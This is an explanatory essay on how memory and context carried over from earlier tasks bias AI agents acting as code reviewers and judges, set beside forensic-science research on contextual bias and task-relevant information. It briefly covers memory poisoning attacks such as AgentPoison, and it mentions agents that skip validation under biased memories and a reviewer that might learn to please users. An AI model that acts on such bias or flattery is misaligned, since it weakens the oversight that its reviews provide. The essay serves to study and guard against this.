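# Shielding AI agents' judgments from irrelevant memory and context

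## How information from earlier tasks reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or calling software tools. One common task is code review, in which the agent approves or sends back a change that a programmer or another agent has proposed to a program. Suppose a reviewing agent has already rejected ten changes today, its saved notes include the line "the user dislikes delays", and it now receives an eleventh change. Whether that change has a fault depends on the code and the job the code has to do. The ten rejections concerned other code, though they may matter a little if the same author keeps making the same mistake, and the user's impatience doesn't affect whether the program will crash. The agent reads all of it anyway, and on a close call either the rejections or the note could change its decision. The note would presumably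 favour approval. The rejections could lead the agent to repeat its earlier decision, or to approve the change to balance them out.

A large language model (LLM) produces each output using only its context window (all the text it can read at that moment) and what it learned in training. The agent's instructions, old conversation, saved notes and the new code arrive in that window as one long text, separated at most by some labels and headings.

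A reviewing agent of this kind is also an LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores, approves or compares outputs. When it reviews another agent's code, it is also an overseer, meaning a person or model that checks an agent's work or actions. Carried-over information is anything from an earlier task, session, user or agent that is present when the reviewer makes a new judgment. Some of it helps, but some is task-irrelevant, meaning that it does not change how probable the evidence is under any of the hypotheses being considered (here, that the change is sound or that it is faulty). Contamination is a shift in the judgment caused by task-irrelevant information.

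### The memory pipeline

When a session ends, the next one starts from a fresh context, a new model call with none of the earlier conversation or memory in it. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, asks about dinner another day, and gets a suggestion of chicken. The usual fix is persistent memory, in which software saves text from earlier sessions and places it in the context window of later ones. Mem0 is a popular system for doing this and is fairly representative of the others.

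Mem0 first extracts facts from the conversation. After each exchange, it gives a language model the new pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and asks for the facts worth keeping. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0 on simulated conversations about moral dilemmas, with up to four turns on each side. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 notes and 47 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The paper's error analysis pointed to extraction as the main source of trouble, because the notes kept the user's mistaken belief and dropped the context that corrected it.

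Other systems archive the raw messages, write summaries, or break the text into linked facts for a graph, according to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a comparison of memory designs. In GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, the agent itself decides when to write a note. GitHub (2026) gives a sample note from a code reviewer that has seen the same version number in three files: "API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation." The note comes with a reason and the places in the code that support it.

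Next, the system files the note. Mem0 fetches the ten stored notes closest in meaning and has the model choose one of four operations: add the new note, use it to extend an old one, delete an old one that it contradicts, or do nothing. Filing can change what a note means. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that a summariser with full permission to edit the store can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. In the same way, "I'd rather not wait on this one" could become "dislikes delays", which omits that the user was talking about one occasion.

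Retrieval then picks the notes that will enter a new task. The standard method, described in *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), scores each stored entry for similarity to the question, or to keywords from it, and takes the top few. Similarity is a poor measure of relevance. For example, a code change that edits a timeout setting resembles a note about a user who dislikes delays, so the note may be retrieved even though the user's temperament is no guide to the right timeout. Some products skip the matching. Copilot loads the most recent notes for the repository (the project's store of code), according to GitHub. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes into every session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

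Last comes insertion, in which software pastes the retrieved notes into the prompt. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, write the agent's input as

x = [S ‖ M ‖ T ‖ q]

where S is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), M the memories, T the description of the tool that the agent can call, and q the user's request. The double bar means only that one text follows another. The agent's action depends on x as a whole, and nothing in this arrangement stops M from influencing a choice that the request alone should settle.

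Storing only useful notes does not solve this problem, because the same note can be useful for one question and useless for the next. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that a user has bought and held bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the note suggests that a less introductory answer will do. If the user asks what to invest in, the note is background, but it is not evidence that bitcoin would be a suitable investment now. If the user wants help with a résumé, the note is irrelevant. A system therefore needs to know the question before it can judge whether a note is useful. According to the paper, systems typically paste the note in verbatim at that point and leave the model to work out whether and how it applies.

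### Routes into the context window

Information from earlier tasks can also reach the agent directly, most simply through the running conversation. If the agent reviewed all eleven changes in one session, the ten rejections are in the context window word for word, along with the agent's reasons and any complaints from the user. There was no extraction or retrieval step that could have left them out.

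A user profile gives an agent facts about the user. Copilot's memory once held only facts about a repository. Since May, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026), it has also held personal preferences, such as commit style and tone, which apply across all repositories and Copilot agents. However, GitHub's documentation states that Copilot's code reviewer uses only repository facts, not user preferences, so a note about a user's impatience would not affect its reviews.

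Agents also keep their own records. By default, Claude Code writes itself notes on build commands, debugging insights and the user's corrections. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can turn past conversations into memory files in the background, but users have to switch the feature on. OpenAI's *Memories* describes separate settings for whether new conversations feed future memories and whether later sessions use existing ones. A team could therefore record a reviewer's work without letting any of that record into later reviews.

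Shared memory stores can carry information from one user's tasks to another's. Copilot's coding agent, reviewer and command-line tool share the facts it stores about a repository, as do all the people who use its memory there. Individual subscribers have had the feature on by default since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). The reviewer can therefore start its first session on a project with other people's conclusions already in its context.

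Information also reaches an agent when another agent passes work to it. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers two ways of doing this. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains that in a handoff, the receiving agent by default sees the full message history except system messages, whereas an agent used as a tool sees a single input string. A reviewer that gets the eleventh change by default handoff therefore sees the ten earlier rejections, even if it made none of them. If the same reviewer is used as a tool, it sees what the calling agent put in the string, which could be the code alone or the code plus a remark that the last ten changes were bad.

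Companies build these memory systems because memory helps, and a designer who deletes all of it loses some of that benefit. In GitHub's trials with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes) with memory on and 83% with it off. Positive feedback on the code reviewer's comments rose from 75% to 77%. Both figures measure acceptance, and a reviewer that had only learned to please its users might also get more positive feedback. But GitHub also found that memory improved the reviewer's precision by 3% and its recall by 4% on a test set of pull requests.

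### Contamination without an attacker

Much of the security research on agent memory concerns poisoning, in which an attacker plants material to steer later behaviour. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives memory and context poisoning its own entry in its Top 10 for agentic applications. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, describes the worry that an agent will carry untrusted input forward. Lin and colleagues cite one attack, AgentPoison, that succeeded more than 80% of the time even with a poison rate under 0.1%. Poisoning requires an attacker with a motive and access, and keeping that attacker out is a computer security problem.

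Contamination can occur even when everyone acts in good faith and the stored information was correct for the person who gave it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a clinical database for several users. One user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. When another user later asks for last year's count, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the earlier definition without saying so and answers two instead of zero.

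The terminology is not settled. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses "unintended long-term state poisoning" for cases in which routine chats lead an agent to turn a local preference or passing request into a permanent default, such as asking for confirmation less often. The paper's main threat model has no attacker, so these cases belong with contamination despite the name.

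A defence against false memories may do nothing about true but irrelevant ones. GitHub tested Copilot by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations. The agents looked up the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the notes. But a true memory, such as "The user dislikes delays", would pass any fact-check and still bias a review.

### Measuring what a memory does

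To test whether information from an earlier task, such as an old note, changed an agent's judgment, researchers have the agent judge the same case with and without it and measure the difference. A single judgment is not enough, because an agent that approves something after reading the note might have approved it anyway. Researchers need to run each version several times because models can give different answers to the same prompt.

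Yang and colleagues chose tasks that their agent, running on GPT-4o, got right without another user's material. They then added one earlier interaction by another user to the store and ran the tasks again, three times for each pairing of task and interaction. The output changed in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers had picked interactions that would cause errors if the agent reused them, so the figures show how readily GPT-4o, a 2024 model, carries a convention over. They don't estimate how often this happens in an ordinary office.

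However, comparing verdicts with and without a note can't show how much of the difference comes from the note's content. Adding a note to an empty memory also makes the prompt longer and more personal, which might distract the model or lead it to tailor its answer whatever the note is about. A neutral-memory control separates these effects by adding a third condition, with a note of similar length and form whose content favours neither verdict, such as "the user grows tomatoes". Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 10 of 100 faulty changes with no memory, 14 with the tomato note and 30 with the note about delays. Of the 20 extra approvals with the delay note, 4 are then due to having any memory at all and 16 to the note's content.

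Dabas and colleagues ran this three-way comparison on 105 synthetic professional tasks, in each of which an agent had to choose settings for a tool. One group of tasks comes close to the reviewing agent's situation: the memories describe a user who prefers speed and hates waiting, and the danger is that the agent skips validation or shortens timeouts. In one task the user likes to skim novels, and the agent, about to merge a large product catalogue, has to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in structure, length and level of detail. For each condition c, the researchers took the task's critical settings, P\*, and counted those that flipped from their no-memory value towards a worse one, D_c. That gives a degradation rate for neutral memories (n) and for biased ones (b), and the difference between the two is the effect of content:

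r_c = |D_c| / |P\*|,  Δ = r_b − r_n

Across eight models, the neutral rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 and the biased rate between 0.38 and 0.83, so most of the effect came from content. Subtracting the neutral rate also helps remove chance variation, because a model sometimes chooses a worse setting on a second run for no particular reason. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3, all older than the strongest systems of December 2026. The tasks are also worst cases by design. A language model reworked each one over four attempts to maximize drift in GPT-5.2, so the rates describe how large the effect can get when someone deliberately tries to produce it.

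The same reasoning applies to tests of filters, because a filter that admits fewer notes also shortens the prompt, and the shorter prompt might itself reduce failures. Liu and Ding compared one of their filters with random and relevance-ranked selections of the same number of notes per question, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the answers. The filter still produced fewer failures on questions of objective fact, which is evidence that its choice of notes mattered.

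Forensic science is the model for the remedies because its examiners face the same problem. They must judge a fingerprint or a DNA mixture on its own features, often while knowing about a confession or a colleague's earlier conclusion. Forensic researchers have measured how such knowledge affects expert judgment, and laboratories have developed procedures for withholding it or for releasing it only after the examiner has recorded a first opinion.

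## What forensic experiments found about irrelevant case information

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print (a mark left at a crime scene) with a print from a known person. They decide that the two came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the marks don't allow a conclusion. A suspect's confession may be strong evidence of guilt, but it doesn't change the ridges in either print, so it is task-irrelevant for the comparison. Examiners often hear about it anyway. To test whether such knowledge affects judgments, researchers have given experts evidence they had already judged, this time with different case information.

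### Old fingerprints with new stories

Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) took prints that five fingerprint experts had each matched in the past and slipped them back into the experts' work. The experts had agreed to be tested but didn't know when. The researchers told them the prints were from the Madrid train bombing case, in which the FBI had wrongly matched a print to the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield. They then asked the experts to ignore that information and judge only the prints. The Psychologist reported that one expert repeated the identification, three now said the prints did not match and one could not decide. Charlton, a fingerprint expert himself, had been certain the experts would not change their minds and had urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

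It is striking that four of the five experts reversed their judgments, but the story they were given was extreme. The experiment also had no control, so some of them might have changed their minds on a second look without any story.

Dror and Charlton added that control in a second experiment, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). Six experts with at least five years' experience of latent prints each reexamined eight pairs of prints that they had judged years before, four as identifications and four as exclusions. Two outside experts confirmed that all the old conclusions were correct and rated half of the pairs as difficult. Four pairs came with no case information. The other four came with routine case information that pointed against the expert's old decision, such as a confession for a past exclusion, or the suspect being in police custody at the time of the crime for a past identification.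 The experts used their normal equipment and had unlimited time.

| Old decision | Information added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | None | 1 of 12 |
| Identification | Pointed to exclusion (e.g. suspect in custody) | 4 of 12 |
| Exclusion | None | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | Pointed to identification (e.g. confession) | 0 of 12 |

The experts changed 4 of 24 decisions (17%) when a story was attached and 2 of 24 (8%) when there was no story. Later papers, including *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), repeat the 17% figure, but the effect of the stories is the difference between the two rates, which is two decisions. If stories made no difference and the six changes fell at random across the 48 trials, at least four would land on the pairs with stories about one time in three. One expert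 made three of the six changes.

More surprisingly, all four changes that experts made after hearing a story came when the story pointed away from a match. No expert went from an exclusion to an identification after hearing of a confession, and the one switch in that direction came on a pair with no story. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a confession leads examiners to see a match that isn't there, which is the usual worry about this kind of bias, although twelve trials are too few to rule it out.

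### A DNA mixture without its case

DNA evidence is generally seen as more objective than fingerprints, and this is largely true for a clean sample from one person. A mixture of DNA from several people is harder to interpret, because the analyst has to work out from a chart of peaks whether a given suspect could be one of them.

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used a DNA mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the assailants had testified, in return for a lesser sentence, against other men who denied taking part. State law barred the testimony without corroboration, so the prosecution depended on the DNA result. The laboratory's analysts concluded that one of the accused men could not be excluded as a contributor. The researchers gave the same charts and technical details, but no information about the case, to 17 analysts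 who all did casework at one accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

This shows that analysts disagree about mixtures. The 17 analysts followed the same guidelines, looked at the same charts and knew nothing of the case, so case information can't explain why they split three ways. Laboratories also disagree when they put a number on the conclusion. Dror and Hampikian cite work by John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of the chance that a random person would fit the same profile ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 10¹⁵.

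The experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of the plea bargain, because nobody randomly assigned analysts to hear about it or not. One group had worked on a live prosecution and the other on a research exercise, and the two may also have differed in training or local practice. The researchers also chose the case, and if they chose it because the original conclusion looked doubtful, disagreement was likely from the start. Dror and Hampikian say only that the context "appears to have influenced" the interpretation, and they add that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. In their summary, Stewart and Kukucka omit that caution and state that analysts formed different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain.

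### The wider literature and the null results

Dror was an author of all three experiments, so they don't independently confirm one another. The broadest check on them is a systematic review, *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (2019), by Cooper and Meterko, who both worked at the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people. They searched three databases and the reference lists of the articles they found, and two reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts. The review included 29 studies in 14 disciplines. Eleven of the studies were about fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes an anthropology study that tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected experts' judgment of its sex from the bones.

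Information about the suspect or the crime influenced the conclusions of practitioners and trainees in 9 of 11 studies. Knowledge of an earlier examiner's decision and the way examiners received the comparison samples (for example, a single suspect's hair instead of hairs from several people) each influenced conclusions in 4 of 4 studies. These results are fairly consistent, but they only count the studies that found an effect and don't show how large the effects were. Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to provide useful evidence. Small studies are also more likely to be published when they find an effect, which would make the results look more consistent than they are.

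The best-known null result comes from Hall and Player's *Will the introduction of an emotional context affect fingerprint analysis and decision-making?* (2008), which tested 70 volunteer experts from London's Metropolitan Police. Earlier work with non-experts, summarised in the National Institute of Justice's *Does contextual information affect expert opinions?*, had found that emotional case material made people more likely to call ambiguous prints a match, though it did not change their view of clear non-matches. According to the study notes in Coggle's *Hall & Player (2008)*, Hall and Player placed an ambiguous print from a known finger on the corner of a £50 note and randomly assigned each expert to read a report of either a forgery or a murder in which the suspect shot the victim. Of those who read the murder report, 52% felt that it had affected their analysis, compared with 6% of those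 who read the forgery report, but the two groups' decisions did not differ significantly, as Coggle's *criminal psychology topic 2* records.

This was a randomised experiment with more than ten times as many experts as Dror and Charlton's, so it deserves weight. It does not directly contradict their result, because neither case report suggested whether the prints matched. It tested whether a shocking crime changes an examiner's standards, whereas a confession or an alibi implies what the answer should be. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect, because an experiment with two groups of 35 would detect a true difference between 8% and 17% less than one time in five. What the experts felt also differed from what they decided, so asking people whether information influenced them is a poor way to find out.

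### Ambiguous evidence, expertise and effort

Irrelevant information should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, attribute this to people weighing the evidence against their expectations. Learning that a suspect has an alibi won't change a fingerprint examiner's conclusion if the ridge evidence is well above the threshold for an identification, but it can reverse the conclusion if the evidence is only just above it. Counting reversed decisions therefore misses some of the influence, since an examiner may become less confident and still give the same answer.

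Stewart and Kukucka list studies that fit this account. Case information had a stronger effect on judgments of difficult fingerprints than easier ones, distorted bitemarks than pristine ones, and inconclusive polygraph charts than conclusive ones. *Why Experts Make Errors* is weaker support than it first appears. Five of the six decisions that experts changed concerned difficult prints. On those prints, they changed 3 of 12 decisions with a story and 2 of 12 without one. On the easier prints, they changed 1 of 12 with a story and none without. The stories therefore added one change in each group, while difficulty clearly increased inconsistency in general.

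A better test is *A Biased Opinion*, which made a fingerprint-matching task measurably harder and attached made-up DNA results to each case. Participants became more open to the DNA results as the task got harder. Misleading results lowered their accuracy when they were doing well, and correct results raised it when they were doing badly.

Expertise does not remove the problem, and Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that it can make it worse. Experienced examiners work quickly because they know where to look and what to expect, and an expectation based on a confession can guide their attention in the same way. On this view, honest and competent examiners can be biased, and trying harder won't remove the bias. People are poor at noticing their own biases, and trying to suppress a thought can make it more prominent. The five experts in the Mayfield experiment were explicitly told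 to disregard the story, and four of them still changed their answers, but the experiment had no control, so nobody can say how many did so because of the story.

Dror also says that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but the evidence for this is less clear. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested verification, the stage at which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. Context affected both experts and novices, but it affected novices more. Under biasing conditions, novices made 46 errors and experts made 4. The experts leaned away from identification, much as Dror and Charlton's experts did when they changed their minds. Examiners who fear a false identification above all may find a reason for doubt more persuasive than a reason for confidence. In a study of 195 members of the public, Curley and colleagues found that better face-recognition ability didn't protect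 people from biasing statements, but only one participant scored high enough to count as a "super-recogniser", so the study provides little evidence about experts.

### The case for letting examiners know more

Some practitioners object that context makes conclusions more accurate. Detectives are often right about whom to suspect, so leaning towards their view will often move an examiner towards the correct conclusion. *A Biased Opinion* partly supports this, since correct DNA results helped participants who were struggling.

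Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) answer this objection in *Science, evidence, law, and justice* with a mathematical model by William Thompson, a scholar of forensic evidence. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on less evidence, which can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The objection and the reply can both be right. Suppose an examiner makes 1,000 comparisons, half of them true matches. Working from the prints alone, she identifies 400 of the 500 true matches and wrongly declares a match in 1 of the other 500 comparisons. After reading the detectives' notes, she accepts weaker evidence, identifying 450 true matches and wrongly declaring 10. Her total correct calls rise from 899 to 940, but the number of people wrongly tied to a crime rises from 1 to 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false match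 is than a missed one, and criminal courts treat a false match as far worse.

Giving examiners irrelevant case information causes another problem, which Dror describes as double counting. A jury that hears about an eyewitness and then about a DNA match will treat them as separate pieces of evidence. If the analyst leaned towards a match because of what the eyewitness had said, the jury counts the eyewitness twice. A blinded examiner, who isn't given such information, may be less accurate on some cases taken alone but gives the court evidence it didn't already have.

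The experiments support the modest claim that irrelevant case information can change trained examiners' conclusions, most often on close calls. Knowing an earlier examiner's answer is among the better-supported sources of bias. The experiments don't establish how often bias changes conclusions in ordinary casework, or that every upsetting detail has an effect. *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), from OSAC, the American body that coordinates forensic standards, also calls for more research on how cognitive factors affect fingerprint examiners. But a laboratory doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm before it starts withholding irrelevant facts, because examiners don't need them for the comparison.

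### How often laboratories receive irrelevant information

Many laboratories ask for irrelevant case information. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?*, collected 97 forms that police and others fill in when they send fingerprints for analysis, covering 148 accredited American laboratories. About one form in six (16.5%) requested information with a high potential for bias and no discernible relevance to comparing prints. According to preliminary results in CSAFE's *Evidence submission forms are critical to accurate forensic evidence analysis*, nearly all the forms requested information about the suspect, including details such as race and criminal history, and some asked whether the suspect was a flight risk.

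A form shows only what a laboratory requests. Officers may leave boxes blank, and a clerk may remove the form before the examiner sees the prints. *What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2023) gives more direct evidence from a later survey of 284 practising examiners. The type of offence was available to 90.5% of them, the suspect's name to 76.1% and the victim's name to 73.9%. But the only kinds of information that most examiners routinely reviewed were the description of the evidence and the method of collecting it, both of which can be relevant to the comparison.

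Many examiners already leave irrelevant information unread. This is encouraging, but it relies on each examiner's restraint, and a name or an offence at the top of a page is hard not to read. Examiners in smaller laboratories had access to more kinds of information and often reviewed more of them. According to Dror, over 40% of formal requests for examination include criminal history, one of the more prejudicial items.

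### From examiners to language models

Like forensic examiners, reviewing agents are most likely to be swayed by irrelevant information when a decision is close. Dror and Charlton's experiment compared paired judgments made with and without such information, and researchers test the effect of agents' memories in the same way.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI models. Explanations of human bias draw on emotion, fatigue, the wish to close a case and the consequences of a professional mistake. There is no reason to assume that a model's errors have the same causes or the same direction, and only experiments on models can show whether they do. A model's judgment might be unaffected by details of a murder that would upset an examiner, but still change because of a bland note about somebody's preferences.

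An AI agent's memory is easier to control than an examiner's. An examiner who has heard about a confession can't unlearn it, so the laboratory has to find a colleague who hasn't heard. A developer can run the same model again in a fresh context that leaves out the note, provided that the software doesn't reload it from persistent memory. The developer can also keep an exact copy of the text the model read, whereas nobody has a full list of what an examiner learned from a form or a conversation in the corridor.

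Testing becomes much easier for the same reason. To get 48 judgments, Dror and Charlton had to find old cases, wait until the experts were unlikely to recognise them, and arrange the test in secret. A researcher can give a model the same code change a thousand times, half of them with the note, without any memory carrying over between runs. The researcher can also add a neutral-memory control, which had no equivalent in Dror and Charlton's experiment.

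But copies of a model are poor substitutes for a second examiner. The 17 DNA analysts brought different experience to the same charts, and their disagreement suggested that the evidence was weak. Seventeen runs of one model share the same training and may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among analysts would be. A model that learned about a famous case or a public software project in training may also draw on that knowledge even when its context window contains only the evidence.

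## A test for which information to withhold

A developer who runs a code reviewer in a fresh context still has to decide what to put in it. The reviewer needs the code and usually needs to know what it's for, but doesn't need everything the developer knows. Forensic laboratories face the same choice. The best-known answer is a 2015 statement by the National Commission on Forensic Science, an advisory body to the US Department of Justice. *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* recommends that examiners rely only on task-relevant information when they analyse evidence, and it defines the term.

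### The definition

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, writes the definition in terms of two competing hypotheses. H is the hypothesis that two items, such as two fingerprints, have a common source. A is the hypothesis that they have different sources. E is the evidence, meaning the patterns that the examiner can observe in both items, and CI is some piece of contextual information. The expression p(E|H) means the probability of seeing this evidence if H is true. The context counts as task-irrelevant when both of these equations hold:

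p(E|H,CI) = p(E|H)  and  p(E|A,CI) = p(E|A)

In words, learning CI doesn't change how probable the evidence is, either if the items match or if they don't. If either equation fails, the information is relevant.

Suppose an examiner learns that a print came from a curved surface. Curvature distorts prints, so small differences between the two patterns are more likely when the same finger made both. That changes p(E|H), so the examiner should know about the curvature. A confession changes neither p(E|H) nor p(E|A), because the ridges should agree closely if the suspect left the print and disagree if he didn't, whether or not he confessed.

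For a code reviewer, H could be the hypothesis that a change is faulty, A that it is sound, and E the code itself. Suppose the reviewer has a note that several parts of the program will run this function at the same time. Sound code would then normally include a lock, which makes those parts take turns. If the change has no lock, the note makes the code much less probable under A, so the note is relevant. The note about the user's dislike of delays doesn't change the code's probability under either H or A. Nobody calculates these numbers for a real code change, but a developer can ask whether the note would alter what faulty code, or sound code, is likely to look like.

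Task-relevance is narrower than relevance in everyday speech. A confession is task-irrelevant, but it still raises the prior, which is the probability of H before anyone looks at the prints. In a code review, an author's record of faulty changes likewise raises the prior that a new change is faulty. The user's impatience doesn't raise the prior, so nobody can justify including it by arguing that it makes the reviewer more accurate.

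Whether information is relevant also depends on the stage of the work. According to the commission, a witness's statement may help someone decide what to collect at a crime scene, become irrelevant when an analyst compares the samples, and matter again when someone assesses the whole case. Someone therefore has to read everything to decide who should see what. The commission suggests giving this job to a case manager, who knows the full case and passes each analyst only what they need. In a system of agents, a separate model or program could do this filtering.

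### How a lower threshold weakens a verdict

Thompson's model shows how much a verdict loses in value when irrelevant information leads an examiner to declare a match on less similarity.

In the model, each pair of prints has some degree of perceived similarity. For non-matching pairs, similarity follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For matching pairs, the mean is 3.52 and the standard deviation is 1.54, so most look more similar than non-matching pairs, but the two curves overlap. Thompson got these values by fitting the model to results from a large accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. The examiners in that test behaved as if they declared an identification when similarity was above 2.97, an exclusion when it was below 1.21, and an inconclusive result in between.

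A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the evidence is the examiner's report of an identification. Its likelihood ratio is the share of matching pairs above the threshold t, divided by the share of non-matching pairs above it:

LR(t) = [1 − Φ((t − 3.52) / 1.54)] / [1 − Φ(t)]

Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. At the threshold of 2.97, the numerator is 0.640 and the denominator is 0.00149, so the ratio is about 430.

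| Threshold | Matching pairs identified | Non-matching pairs identified | Likelihood ratio | Thompson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 64% | 0.15% | 430 | about 500 |
| 2.75 | 69% | 0.30% | 232 | about 250 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | 37 | 38.7 |

Thompson's published ratios differ somewhat from those his stated parameters produce. At a threshold of 2.00, for example, he reports that 88% of matching pairs are identified, but the curve gives 84%. Both sets of ratios fall steeply as the threshold is lowered. Lowering it from 2.97 to 2.00 raises correct identifications by less than a third but multiplies false ones by about 15. This pattern holds for the curves Thompson fitted, but his claim that it is a general property of overlapping normal curves is slightly too strong. It can fail at very high thresholds if matching pairs vary less than non-matching ones.

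The face-recognition experiment by Curley and colleagues allows a rough check on real people. Before deciding whether a photograph matched a person in a video, participants read that someone with exceptional face-recognition ability had called it a match, had called it a non-match, or had not seen it. The statements were wrong half the time, so they carried no information. With low-quality video, the average scores imply that a participant's "match" answer had a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 with no earlier verdict, 2.9 after an earlier "match" and 3.7 after an earlier "non-match". An earlier verdict that shifts the threshold would produce this pattern. However, the differences are small, and the increase in false matches after an earlier "match", compared with no verdict, was not statistically significant.

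### The criminalist's paradox

Curley, Munro and Lages (2020), in *An inconvenient truth*, argue that researchers have assumed that bias reduces accuracy, when it may sometimes improve it. Kaye (2015), in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, points out that statisticians, for example, often choose biased estimators because they tend to be closer to the true value when data are limited.

In *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, Thompson (2011) accepts that context can make examiners more accurate but argues that they should avoid it anyway. He imagines an analyst who can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect's, then declares a match after hearing that the suspect has confessed to touching the object. Confessions are usually true, so the analyst has probably improved his chance of being right. But the jury will hear about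 the confession too, and will count it twice. By trying to give the right answer, the analyst makes the court more likely to reach the wrong one, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox.

The jury could correctly combine the confession and the fingerprint analyst's report, giving each full weight, if the two were conditionally independent. That is, once we knew whether the suspect left the print, learning about the confession wouldn't help us predict the analyst's report. This no longer holds if the analyst has heard the confession. The harm is greatest when the confession is false, because that is when the court most needs an analyst who might contradict it.

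Thompson describes the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan who was wrongly convicted of rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that he could have contributed to a mixed sample. The analyst knew about the identification before doing the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. The two pieces of evidence seemed to support each other, but later DNA testing excluded him. Two agents that read each other's notes before giving their opinions could produce the same false agreement.

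*People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones* (Kukucka, 2020) uses a simpler example to explain why accuracy is the wrong measure. Someone with no training in fingerprints could be fairly accurate by looking up the DNA result and repeating it, but their opinion would add nothing for a court that already had that result.

Context also makes it harder to find out whether a method works. Kaye cites a study that compared microscopic hair examinations with DNA tests and found that the examinations had some value. The examiners had not been blind to other information about the cases, so nobody can tell how much of their success came from the hair. Similarly, if a code reviewer does well on a test while its memory contains other agents' verdicts, the score doesn't show how well it reads code.

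The double-counting argument is sound as a matter of probability, but its practical importance is uncertain. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, note that nobody has tested how examiners' use of irrelevant information affects criminal verdicts. They add that such a study may be impossible, partly because it is hard to establish which verdicts were correct.

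### A simulated legal system

In place of such a study, Thompson simulated a very simple legal system. An eyewitness and a forensic examiner assess each suspect. The eyewitness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both witnesses identify the suspect, and acquits if the eyewitness doesn't identify him or the examiner excludes him. If the eyewitness identifies him and the forensic result is inconclusive, the chance of conviction is 50%.

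Thompson then lowered the examiner's thresholds for identification and exclusion together. He scored each correct verdict as +1, each false acquittal as −1 and each false conviction as −10. The scores below are totals per 100 suspects.

| Thresholds (identification / exclusion) | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Score if 10% are guilty | Score if 50% are guilty | Score if 90% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
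| 3.50 / 1.75 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 / 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.50 / 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.00 / 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.30% | 33 | 40 | 47 |
| 1.75 / 0.00 | 76.4% | 8.10% | 15 | 32 | 49 |

High thresholds give the best score if most suspects are innocent, but the lowest thresholds do if 90% are guilty. The lowest thresholds convict many more guilty people, and there are few innocent people to convict by mistake. Even then, an innocent suspect is 13 times as likely to be convicted under the lowest thresholds as under the highest.

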